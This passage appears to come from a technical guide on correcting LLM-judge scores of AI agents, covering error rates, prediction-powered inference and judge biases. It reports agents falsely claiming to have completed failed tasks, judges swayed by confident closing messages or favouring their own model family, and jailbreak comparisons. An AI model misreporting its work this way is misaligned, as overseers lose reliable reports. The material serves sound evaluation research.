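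Lee and colleagues also show that the raw rate is too high when *p* is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*) and too low when *p* is above it. For this judge, the crossover is at 50%. Most harmful events are much rarer than that, so the raw rate will usually make the agent look worse than it is, and sometimes much worse. For example, an agent that leaks in 1% of runs would get a measured rate of 10.8%.

Errors in the estimates of *s* and *f* carry over into the corrected leak rate. If the *f* of 10% came from 5 errors in 50 clean runs, its 95% interval is about 4% to 21%. With *s* held at 90%, the corrected leak rate is about 30% if *f* is 4% and about 13% if *f* is 21%, so 50 clean runs are too few to distinguish between these leak rates.

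A full interval also has to include the uncertainty in *s* and *q*. Lee and colleagues use this approximate variance for the corrected rate, where *n* is the number of runs that only the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled clean runs and labelled leaks:

[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* − *f*)²

If the 30% came from 1,000 runs and the 90% from 45 of 50 leaks, their method, which includes a small adjustment for sample size, gives an interval of about 14% to 33%. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 27% to 33%. Grading another 10,000 runs with the judge would hardly narrow the corrected interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 clean runs.

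The formula also shows which labels to collect. With a leak rate of 25%, the term for *f* has a weight of 0.75², nine times the 0.25² weight of the term for *s*. When the event is uncommon, extra labels on clean runs usually help more than extra labels on runs where it occurred. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind as a pilot, then splitting further labels between the two kinds based on the errors the pilot reveals.

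Evaluators can also get an interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. Its *s* was 61 out of 70 and its *f* was 3 out of 94. The researchers resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values of *s* and *f* and repeating the correction. They resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble one another. Evaluators of agents should likewise resample whole tasks if the agent attempted each task several times. If a score combines several attempts, they should correct the single-attempt rate before combining, as a later section explains.

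### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the score without estimating *s* and *f* separately. It takes the judge's average over the runs that only the judge has graded, then subtracts the judge's average error on a labelled random sample. In the broadband company's 200 labelled runs, the judge flagged 24% and the specialists found leaks in 20%, so the judge's rate was 4 points too high. If the judge flags 22% of another 2,000 runs, the estimate is 22% − 4%, or 18%.

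A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the other runs − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ at 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ at 0 it ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the weight that makes the estimate most precise for yes-or-no verdicts. With *m* labelled runs and *n* others, it is

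λ = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

For the broadband company, λ is about 0.56, so the estimate is 20% + 0.56 × (22% − 24%), or about 19%. The choice of method affects the margin of error more than the estimate. The variance formulas that Chen and colleagues compare give roughly these results.

| Method | Estimated leak rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 22% | ±2 points, ignoring the judge's errors |
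| Specialists' labels only | 20% | ±6 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 17% | ±7 points |
| PPI | 18% | ±5 points |
| PPI++ | 19% | ±4 points |

Here, Rogan and Gladen's correction gives a less precise estimate than the specialists' 200 labels alone, because it requires estimating two error rates from those labels and dividing by their difference. PPI++ makes better use of the same labels, but 2,000 extra runs reduce the margin of error only from 6 points to 4. A company that needs a much smaller margin has to pay for more labels or find a better judge.

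Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is always more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction in large samples, provided the labelled sample is random and the judge is imperfect but better than chance. They also tested the methods on people's preferences between chatbot answers, with 10% of each dataset labelled, or about 40 to 50 comparisons. The 90% intervals from Rogan and Gladen's correction were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++. The uncorrected intervals were narrow, but for some combinations of judge and chatbot they never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data.

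### When the corrections fail

Both methods work poorly when *s* is close to *f*, because the judge then flags harmful and clean runs almost equally often. In simulations with an *s* of 60% and an *f* of 40%, Chen and colleagues found that intervals from Rogan and Gladen's correction were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. PPI++ does better because λ shrinks towards zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels and gains little from the judge.

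Fiedler (2026) found judges this weak in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which had two models grade answers to difficult exam questions. For biology answers from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, *s* − *f* was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. Rogan and Gladen's correction produced intervals that covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − *f* with its own interval and making a weaker claim when the difference is low, instead of trying different corrections until one gives a good result.

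Rogan and Gladen's formula can also return a negative rate when the judge flags fewer runs than its false positive rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. That is reasonable for an estimate, but it doesn't mean that the event never happens, and the upper end of the interval may still be well above zero. In the extreme case, the ordering agent's gate flagged nothing, so the formula gives zero or less for any plausible error rates, even though people had confirmed 23 defects. With a labelled random sample, PPI would have returned the human rate from that sample, because the judge's verdicts are all zero and add nothing to the calculation.

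PPI's weakness is that it needs the labelled runs to come from the same population as the rest. Suppose the company reuses its 200 labels for a new set of tasks on which the agent leaks only 5% of the time, and *s* and *f* stay at 80% and 10%. The judge now flags 13.5% of runs. Rogan and Gladen's correction gives the right answer, (13.5 − 10) / 70, or 5%. PPI still subtracts the 4-point correction from the old tasks and gives 9.5%, and PPI++ gives about 14%.

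Rogan and Gladen's correction is therefore better when the event may have become more or less common since the labelling. PPI++ is better when the company can label a random sample of the runs it is reporting on. Rogan and Gladen's correction still requires *s* and *f* to be the same in the labelled runs and the reported runs, and they may be different for a new agent.

Both methods assume the human labels are correct, so neither can fix errors in them. If the specialists miss leaks that the judge flags, the table counts correct verdicts as false positives, and the correction subtracts real leaks. Suppose 6 of the 16 false positives in the broadband sample were leaks that both specialists missed. With the right labels, PPI would give 21% instead of 18%, and Rogan and Gladen's correction would give 20% instead of 17%.

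After the blind labelling, the specialists can reread the runs on which they and the judge differ, without being told which verdict was the judge's. This will catch some of their mistakes. But it can also make the judge look more accurate than it is, because nobody rereads the runs where the judge and the specialists made the same mistake. The company should therefore report the judge's error rates before and after the rereading, and reread some of the agreed runs as well. If two specialists still can't agree on what counts as a leak, the company needs to define a leak more clearly before trying to improve the correction.

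### Estimating graders and agents in one model

The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* (2025) describes a way to study the graders and the agents together. Evaluators fit one statistical model to all the scores, with one term for who graded the run and another for which system produced it. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out the mathematics. For a yes-or-no question such as the leak test, the model could be

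log-odds of a "leak" verdict = baseline + grader effect + agent effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "leak" to the probability of "no leak". Using them keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, with their probabilities, which is useful when there are few labels.

*Skewed Score* demonstrates the method on simulated data. In one example, two language models each answer 50 questions, and a person and a judge score every answer from 1 to 10. The fitted model shows that the judge gives lower scores than the person and that the first language model does better than the second. A researcher can therefore use the same data to compare the language models and check the judge.

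The method also helps somewhat when people disagree. Evaluators can estimate a separate effect for each human grader and each judge, so that one unusually strict specialist doesn't set the standard for everyone. They can add a term for each task to find tasks that everyone scores low, and another to find tasks on which particular graders differ. Dubois and colleagues use this to separate systematic disagreement from random noise, which isn't possible with a single agreement figure.

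But a grader effect is an average shift in scores, so it can be zero even for a bad judge. If the broadband judge missed 16 of the 40 leaks and wrongly flagged 16 clean runs, it would report 40 leaks, as many as the specialists. The model above would estimate a grader effect of zero, although *s* would be only 60%. Evaluators still need the table of counts to see such errors. The published examples are also all simulated, so they show how the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it works on real trajectories.

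The most useful extension for comparing agents is a separate term for each combination of grader and agent. A judge that is equally strict with two agents doesn't change their order, but one that is stricter with the better agent may score it below the worse one.

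## Judges that err more on some agents than on others

The broadband company now wants to know which of two agents solves more of its customers' problems. It gives both agents the same difficult requests and has one judge mark each run as solved or not. The event is now a success, so *s* is the share of solved runs that the judge marks as solved, and *f* is the share of failed runs that it marks as solved. The comparison can go wrong if *s* or *f* differs between the agents, even though the same judge grades both.

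### How the worse agent can score higher

Suppose agent A truly solves 20% of the requests and agent B solves 25%. If *s* is 90% and *f* is 20% for both, the judge scores A at 34% and B at 37.5%. Both scores are too high, and the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, but B still leads. When the error rates are the same for both agents, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*. The agents therefore stay in the same order as long as *s* is larger than *f*, although chance can more easily hide a smaller gap.

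Now suppose A's failures look more like successes than B's do, so that *f* is 20% for A and 5% for B. The judge still recognises 90% of each agent's solved runs.

| Share of all runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly solved | 20% | 25% |
| Solved, and marked as solved | 18% | 22.5% |
| Failed, but marked as solved | 16% | 3.75% |
| **Judge's score** | **34%** | **about 26%** |

The company would choose A, the worse agent. Even a small difference in *f* can reverse the ranking when the agents are close in quality. If *f* were 15% for B instead of 5%, B would score 33.75%, still just below A. Testing both agents on ten times as many requests would only make the company more confident in the wrong ranking.

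The correction from the previous section doesn't help if the company measures the judge's error rates on A's runs and applies them to B's. B's score of 26% would then become about 9%, further from the true 25%.

### Biases measured mainly on chat answers

Some judges favour text from their own model family, meaning the different sizes and versions of one developer's model. This bias is hard to measure because a family's answers may simply be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of older open-weight models to answer 194 chat prompts and to judge the answers, with no judge grading its own. The Qwen judge gave far more support to Qwen's answers than to the others, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest. A fairer test compares how different judges treat the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge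 and 54.4% from the other three judges.

Measured this way, all four families got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of extra support from their own judge. The effect remained after Awuni and colleagues accounted for answer length and human preferences. Familiarity may explain part of it, because text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

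*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of this bias. But *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to child-safety risks, found no strong sign that judges were more lenient toward models from their own families, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. That judge also agreed least with people. It is safest to use a judge from a different family than any tested agent, or at least to check whether a second judge from another family ranks the agents in the same order.

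When a judge compares two answers side by side, their order can affect its verdict. Awuni and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs, or 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random choices would give different winners only about half the time, so the judges must have been responding partly to the order. They chose the first answer about 78% of the time. This can favour one agent, such as when a script always puts the new version first. Evaluators can run both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, but this also discards any real preference the judge had. Grading one trajectory at a time avoids the problem.

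Judges can also fail to follow a rubric's definition of what is safe. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a written safety policy and then changed it. One new version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral questions about sensitive topics as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Leaving out the original policy had almost no effect on their accuracy, which suggests that they had mostly been applying what they learned in training.

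The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule unrelated to their training. Most classified everything correctly under an absurd policy that treated only ball sports as unsafe. But the Claude models and one other model got 15% to 45% of cases wrong when the material was harmful in the ordinary sense but allowed by that policy. The judges changed their verdicts in response to the two realistic policy changes more than twice as often when the verdicts were called "1" and "2", with no mention of safety.

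Alloula and colleagues tested user prompts and chat replies rather than agent trajectories, but the same fault could distort a comparison of agents. The broadband company's rubric counts confirming a guessed phone number as a leak. If the judge labels such confirmations harmless despite the rubric, an agent that leaks by confirming guesses will look safer than one that reads numbers aloud. The company can test for this by reversing one rule in the rubric and rerunning the judge on trajectories where the verdict should change.

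### What happens on agent trajectories

The evidence for family preference is more mixed when judges grade agents. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges graded conversations in which agents handled customer complaints. Each judge favoured its own family most, with GPT-5 showing the weakest preference. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) looked for the same effect in AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent trajectories with expert labels. Only three of 14 comparisons showed a difference unlikely to arise by chance alone, which is not strong evidence given the number of comparisons. In one of the three, a Llama judge was harder on Llama's failed runs than on other agents' failed runs.

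*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) provides data for studying whether judges favor their own model family when grading customer-service and coding agents. Judges from two families marked the steps where they thought an agent had made a mistake, and people then reviewed those marks. Because the reviewers checked only what a judge had flagged, the data are of little use for testing whether a judge overlooks its own family's mistakes.

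Li found a more consistent difference between agents in AgentRewardBench. All 15 automatic evaluators accepted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed runs more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5 points on average, and accepted Llama 3.3's less often, by about 7 points. Claude was the strongest of the four agents and Llama the weakest, so these errors made the gap between them look larger. Four agents are too few to establish a link between ability and judge error, but the pattern led Li to test for one with many more coding agents.

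Long runs may also cause judges to err. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of the same web-agent data, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that succeeds slowly would lose credit under these judges. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat the analysis, and they warn that it does not show that length itself caused the errors. Long runs may differ in other ways, such as task difficulty.

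An agent's habits can even reverse which of two agents scores higher. Li had four judges grade conversations from *τ-bench* between simulated customers and two agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than Claude on the benchmark's check of the final database. GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, scored GPT-4o almost 18 points higher than Claude, with a 95% interval of 12 to 24 points.

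Under the benchmark's policy, an agent should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in fewer than half of its successful retail conversations. The database check does not test for this, but the judge had to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The rule therefore explains at least part of the reversal.

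Some of those rejections may have been right under the written policy. The judge and the database check were measuring different things, and one agent's habits made their results differ widely. Before labeling any runs, evaluators should decide whether following such a rule counts toward success, then use the same definition in the rubric and the reference labels.

### Thirty-five coding agents and three judges

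In the main study, Li examines what happens when a team keeps its judge fixed while the agents change. Li used 35 public entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported faults in real software. All the entries used the same simple software harness with different models or settings. Li compared the judges' verdicts on each agent's proposed fixes, or patches, for 250 faults with the results of the benchmark's tests. The agents solved between 20% and 78% of the tasks.

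The judges read the fault report and the patch, but not the agent's name, its trajectory or the tests. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts before the run ended, so the main results cover the other three, which often accepted failed patches.

| Judge | Median false positive rate | Range across agents | Median share of successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95% | 9.6% |
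| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2% to 69% | 22.2% |

The wide ranges could arise partly because agents fail on different tasks. A strong agent fails mostly on hard tasks, while a weak one also fails on easy tasks, where a bad patch may be easier to recognise. Li therefore compared failed patches for the same fault, and the judges still accepted failures from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the worse half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this within-task measure averaged 0.82 across the three judges. The judges also accepted more of the better agents' successes, but by a smaller margin, so they were worse at telling those agents' successes from their failures.

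This correlation comes from coding tasks and does not show that making an agent more capable causes a judge to accept more of its failures. Stronger models may write more convincing wrong patches, but the study did not test that explanation. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, the correlation was higher, at 0.94. But the follow-up used the same 250 faults, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of tasks.

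Two of Li's registered predictions failed. Li had recorded them in a private repository before reading the relevant verdicts, so there is no public record of the timing. Li expected judges to accept a failed patch more often if other agents had solved the same task, as they had in the web-agent data, but on the coding tasks they accepted it much less often. Li also expected judges to accept more failures when shown the agent's own closing message. In a randomised test, the average change was between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which is consistent with no effect. The judges in that test saw only a patch and a message, so the result may not apply to judges that read whole trajectories.

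The tests may also be wrong. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review 175 patches that failed the tests but that most of the judges accepted. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of them. Those disagreements were no more common for stronger agents, so they don't seem to explain the pattern, but no human has yet checked the patches.

The errors mattered more for deciding whether to release an upgrade than for ranking all 35 agents. The judges' overall rankings agreed fairly well with the tests, but stronger agents tended to get too much credit. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. In eight comparisons the judge found a clear improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in three it missed an improvement that the tests had shown. One change to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 configuration reduced its test score by 0.4 points, a difference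 well within chance, but two judges reported gains of 8 and almost 10 points.

No judge confidently picked the worse version in these 60 comparisons, unlike in the customer-service case. But correcting each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the previous version made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Rerunning the judge on an old set of labelled outputs would not reveal this problem, because it can show only whether the judge has changed, not whether the new agent makes errors that the judge grades differently.

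### When attack success rates are comparable

Safety evaluators often use attack success rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is more dangerous. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two of these rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the test measures both quantities accurately. Their examples are jailbreaks, which change a prompt or a model's settings to get the model to comply with a harmful request.

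One study reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for a competing one. The first attack generated 392 responses to each request and used another model to select the most promising, while the second generated only one. If each independent response has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses have a 98% chance of at least one success. The gap in reported rates therefore does not show that the first jailbreak works better for the same number of attempts.

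The requests can also make the rates misleading. One collection of supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it is not clearly wrong, but the test counts an answer as a successful attack.

Even with the same requests and number of attempts, one judge may not measure two systems equally well, and equal accuracy on both does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed against both systems half the time and the judge is right on 80% of responses from each, yet the measured success rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This would happen if *s* and *f* were 76% and 16% for the first system but 90% and 30% for the second.

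Researchers in one study found that two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judges' error rates can also depend on the jailbreak used. Some jailbreaks add strings of meaningless characters to a prompt, which may make the target model produce confused text that a judge wrongly counts as compliance. Such an attack could appear more effective than one written in ordinary language even if both produced the same number of harmful answers.

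Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target system and each attack method. Their examples come from chat models, but the calculation is the same for agents. The main difficulty is the amount of human labeling required. A test of five attacks on four agents has 20 combinations, so people would have to read 2,000 trajectories to provide 100 labels for each.

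### Correcting scores, giving ranges and auditing

Ameur and colleagues propose a procedure for ranking agents when the judge's errors vary. They assume that these errors depend on whether the agent succeeded and on features of the trajectory, such as its length, the kind of task and the number of tool calls. Under this assumption, the agent's identity has no direct effect on the errors, but the judge's error rate can still differ between agents that produce different trajectories.

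Their formula shows how wrong a corrected score will be if the error rates come from other runs. Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, *s* and *f* the rates used in the correction, and *s*ₐ and *f*ₐ the judge's actual rates on this agent. With enough runs, the corrected score will be off by

[ *p* × (*s*ₐ − *s*) + (1 − *p*) × (*f*ₐ − *f*) ] / (*s* − *f*)

For agent B in the first example, with A's error rates used in the correction, this is 0.75 × (5% − 20%) / 70%, or about −16 points, which is why a true rate of 25% became 9%. The order of two agents reverses when the worse agent's error exceeds the better agent's by more than the true gap between them.

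The procedure starts with a fixed set of tasks and a small random sample of runs for people to label. Evaluators use these labels, along with any earlier ones, to check how well the judge does on different kinds of trajectory. They correct the judge's verdicts on a given kind only if they have labelled both successes and failures of that kind and the judge can tell them apart.

This requirement is hard to meet when trajectories vary in several ways. Ameur and colleagues simulated runs that fell into 48 categories of length, task and tool use, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. With 600 labels, the categories that met this minimum covered only 21% of the runs to be scored. With 4,800 labels, they still covered only 80%.

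If some runs have no suitable labels and people cannot label more, evaluators should report a range. In one of the paper's examples, the correction works for 80% of an agent's runs, and successes among those make up 44.5% of all its runs. The other 20% could all be failures or all be successes, so the agent's success rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. Applying the judge's error rates on short runs to the long ones gives 43.1%, which is below this range.

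When people can label more runs, Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit of each agent. This works like the prediction-powered inference described earlier, except that evaluators predict each run's outcome from both the judge's verdict and the features of the run's trajectory.

Evaluators can also make some runs more likely than others to be selected for labelling, then weight each labelled run by the inverse of its selection probability, so that a run with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten runs. Poor predictions make the result less precise, but they do not bias it as long as the selection is random, its probabilities are known and the prediction for each run does not use that run's own label.

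After the first sample, evaluators can select more runs of the kinds whose outcomes are hardest to predict. In the simulations, giving every run the same chance of selection was almost as efficient, with a variance about 8% above the ideal, so most evaluators can use that simpler approach. Evaluators should also fix the number of labels in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks decisive makes ordinary intervals unreliable. When Ameur and colleagues checked ordinary 95% intervals after every run, every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the simulations. They offer a method that remains valid under repeated checking but gives wider intervals.

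The final step is to report the ranks each agent could have. Suppose the intervals for three agents, adjusted for looking at all three together, are 15% to 24%, 21% to 30% and 35% to 45%. The third agent ranks first. The other two intervals overlap, so either agent could be second, and a leaderboard should not put one above the other. The intervals must also allow for related tasks. In a simulation with eight equally good agents and groups of ten tasks from the same software project, treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between agents in 18.8% of trials. Allowing for the groups reduced this to 3.5%.

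In another simulation with four agents, correcting every score with the same two error rates never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. Its estimates were off by about 17 points on average, compared with about 2 for random audits. But Ameur and colleagues tested the procedure on partly artificial data and had not yet run it with live judges. The results show that it works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often that happens in practice.

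Li's study simulated audits using verdicts from real judges. In each audit, people labelled both versions of an agent on the same 80 random tasks. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true difference between the versions about 94% of the time. Adding the judges' verdicts made the intervals only 5% narrower than using the labels alone, so most of the useful information came from the labels.

Comparing close agents reliably therefore takes many labels. Li considers two versions whose success rates differ by 5 points and whose outcomes differ on a quarter of tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap on future tasks, evaluators would have to label both versions' results on about 780 tasks, or about 610 with help from a fairly informative judge. The broadband company's agents A and B are also 5 points apart. If the company can label only 200 requests, it will probably have to report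 that either agent could be better.

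## What a judge fails to detect, and why a stronger model may not help

When a judge makes too many mistakes, a stronger judge model may help, depending on why the judge was wrong. The broadband company could easily try one by changing a setting and regrading its saved trajectories.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund for nine days without service, and the agent closes with "I've credited your account". The judge marks the request as solved, but the specialists mark it as failed. The judge may be unable to do the task itself. If the refund depends on a complicated tariff, it may have miscalculated the amount, as the agent did. Or the record may lack the evidence, for instance because the billing system rejected the credit a minute after the record ended. Or the judge may have had all the evidence it needed but relied on the agent's confident closing message instead. A stronger model can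 help with the calculation, but it can't detect a rejection that is missing from the record, and it may rely on the closing message just as much.

### Telling the three limits apart

The company can investigate by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the judge on labelled runs. It should include solved runs as well as failed ones, because a change that only makes the judge stricter will make it reject more of both. It should also rerun the judge unchanged to see how much the verdicts vary by chance. Here are some invented results for 60 failed and 60 solved runs.

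| Change | Failed runs accepted | Solved runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 54 |
| None, second run | 23 | 54 |
| Final account records added | 9 | 55 |
| Closing message removed | 22 | 53 |
| Stronger judge model | 21 | 55 |

Most of these errors came from missing evidence. If removing the closing message had greatly reduced the number of failures the judge accepted, that would have suggested the judge was relying on a superficial cue. A large reduction with the stronger model would have suggested that the original judge lacked ability.

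The company should add the account records before it adds the correct answer. A judge that is told the correct refund no longer has to work it out, so any improvement could come from better evidence or from an easier task. Removing the closing message can also remove evidence, such as information the customer asked for. Rewriting the message in a neutral tone keeps that evidence.

### When the evidence is missing

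*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an ordinary model judge as a function of the item it grades and the context the evaluator supplies. If a good run and a bad run look identical in that material, no judge can tell them apart, however capable it is.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how easily evaluators can overlook faults in an agent's run. A script handled refund requests correctly at a simulated support desk, and a program copied its runs and inserted one fault into each copy. The judges graded 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, and 251 of the faulty runs were made from those clean runs. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. For example, an agent that issues the right refund without checking eligibility sends the customer the same message as one that checks.

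A small Qwen model with 14 billion parameters read only the request and the reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in those four groups, but it flagged the original clean runs just as often, so it was not telling faulty runs from clean ones. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the clean originals from its flag rate on the faulty copies, which gives zero for these faults.

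When the same model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The instructions mattered as well as the evidence. When the model was given every step but instructed to assess only the reply, the gap between its flag rates for faulty and clean runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

Even with the full record, the model often missed invented promises that the program had added to the reply. It flagged one of the four every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller Llama model with the same step-by-step instructions flagged every clean run, so its main problem was probably ability. Both models are small and the faults were artificial. Error rates would be different for other judges, but the problem with identical replies would remain.

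### Confident closing messages

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task it failed. The main data were 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, where a program checks the final state. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% were false successes. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that an action must have worked instead of checking.

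Five judges then assessed about 95 false successes and 105 true ones, and gave a confidence with each verdict. Advani used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well they separated the two groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

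| Judge | Whole conversation | Closing message removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

Advani also tried a checklist, a turn-by-turn review, and a record without the agent's messages. No combination scored above 0.65. With about 200 runs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so most of these results are indistinguishable from guessing.

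The task specification listed the actions the agent should have taken, which is more than the agent knew. Because the specification hardly helped the judges, Advani concludes that they had the information and failed to use it. That is probably right for many runs, but Advani also describes a format that cuts tool results to 300 characters, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the judges read the shortened versions.

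The labels are also imperfect. Advani identified false successes by searching the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "has been processed", so an agent that correctly reported a refund but missed another part of the request could count as a false success. A human reviewer agreed with 92 of the 100 false-success labels in a sample.

Advani argues that the judges treat confident language as evidence of completion. The most direct support is a small experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of failed runs to sound successful, leaving the actions unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. So the closing message affects their verdicts, but removing it from the false successes did not make the judges reliable. Similar cues may appear earlier in the conversation, or the judges may not have compared the actions with the request carefully enough.

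The study's other results come from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to use everyday apps such as e-mail and payments. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database instead of sending a closing message. In 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". Three judges read the sequence of calls to the apps, and their best AUROC was 0.54.

This is weak evidence that the judges miss failures. The test compared false successes with runs in which the agent admitted failure, so every run in it had failed. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored no better than chance. The judges also saw only which calls the agent made, not the results.

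### A simpler detector

Advani also trained simple classifiers to find false successes from the words and word pairs in a conversation. On τ²-Bench tasks outside the training data, their AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the best judge. The wording contained much of the signal, which the classifiers could learn from labelled examples.

The paper's most striking comparison is misleading, however, because the two methods were tested on very different sets of runs. If each method flags 10% of runs for review, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the precision figures show that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's set were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's. Even a perfect method that flagged 10% of the judge's runs could have found only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC gives a fairer comparison because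 it does not depend on how common false successes are.

The classifier needs labelled runs from the kind of work it will be used on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. Adding 100 examples of each class from the new domain raised the simplest version to 0.83. A classifier trained on agents from 2024 scored 0.73 on newer ones, so it also needs updating as agents change how they write. When it flagged 10% of runs, half of the flags were false alarms. The broadband company could use it to help choose which runs people read first, but querying the billing system would give better evidence that a refund exists.

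### Hard tool-calling tasks

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether larger models are better at judging agents' plans for a series of tool calls. The benchmark has 3,808 artificial business requests, each with a correct plan. A program compared five agents' plans with the correct ones on choice of tools, arguments, order and coverage. Six judges, from an open model with 20 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, then scored the plans on the same four points, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each.

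Verma and colleagues report "alignment", which is how close the judge's scores are to the program's on average, not the share of correct verdicts. They report that on hard requests without the correct plan, all six judges converged on 77% to 82%. Their full results range from 69% to 85%, but mainly because alignment varies with the agent being graded. Averaged over the five agents, the best and worst judges are less than 2 points apart.

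The hard requests were vaguer versions of the easy ones, with the same correct plan. A vague request can leave several plans reasonable, and even a stronger judge can't tell which one the benchmark expects, so missing information may explain some of the limit.

The scoring also helps explain why the judges performed so similarly. They were told to give full marks by default, and a judge that gave every plan full marks would get an alignment equal to the agent's average score. Changing the default to half marks raised alignment by 1 point or less for the three strongest agents, but by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest. Verma and colleagues take the small change for strong agents as evidence that task difficulty sets the limit, but this small change doesn't show that the judges could recognise the bad plans.

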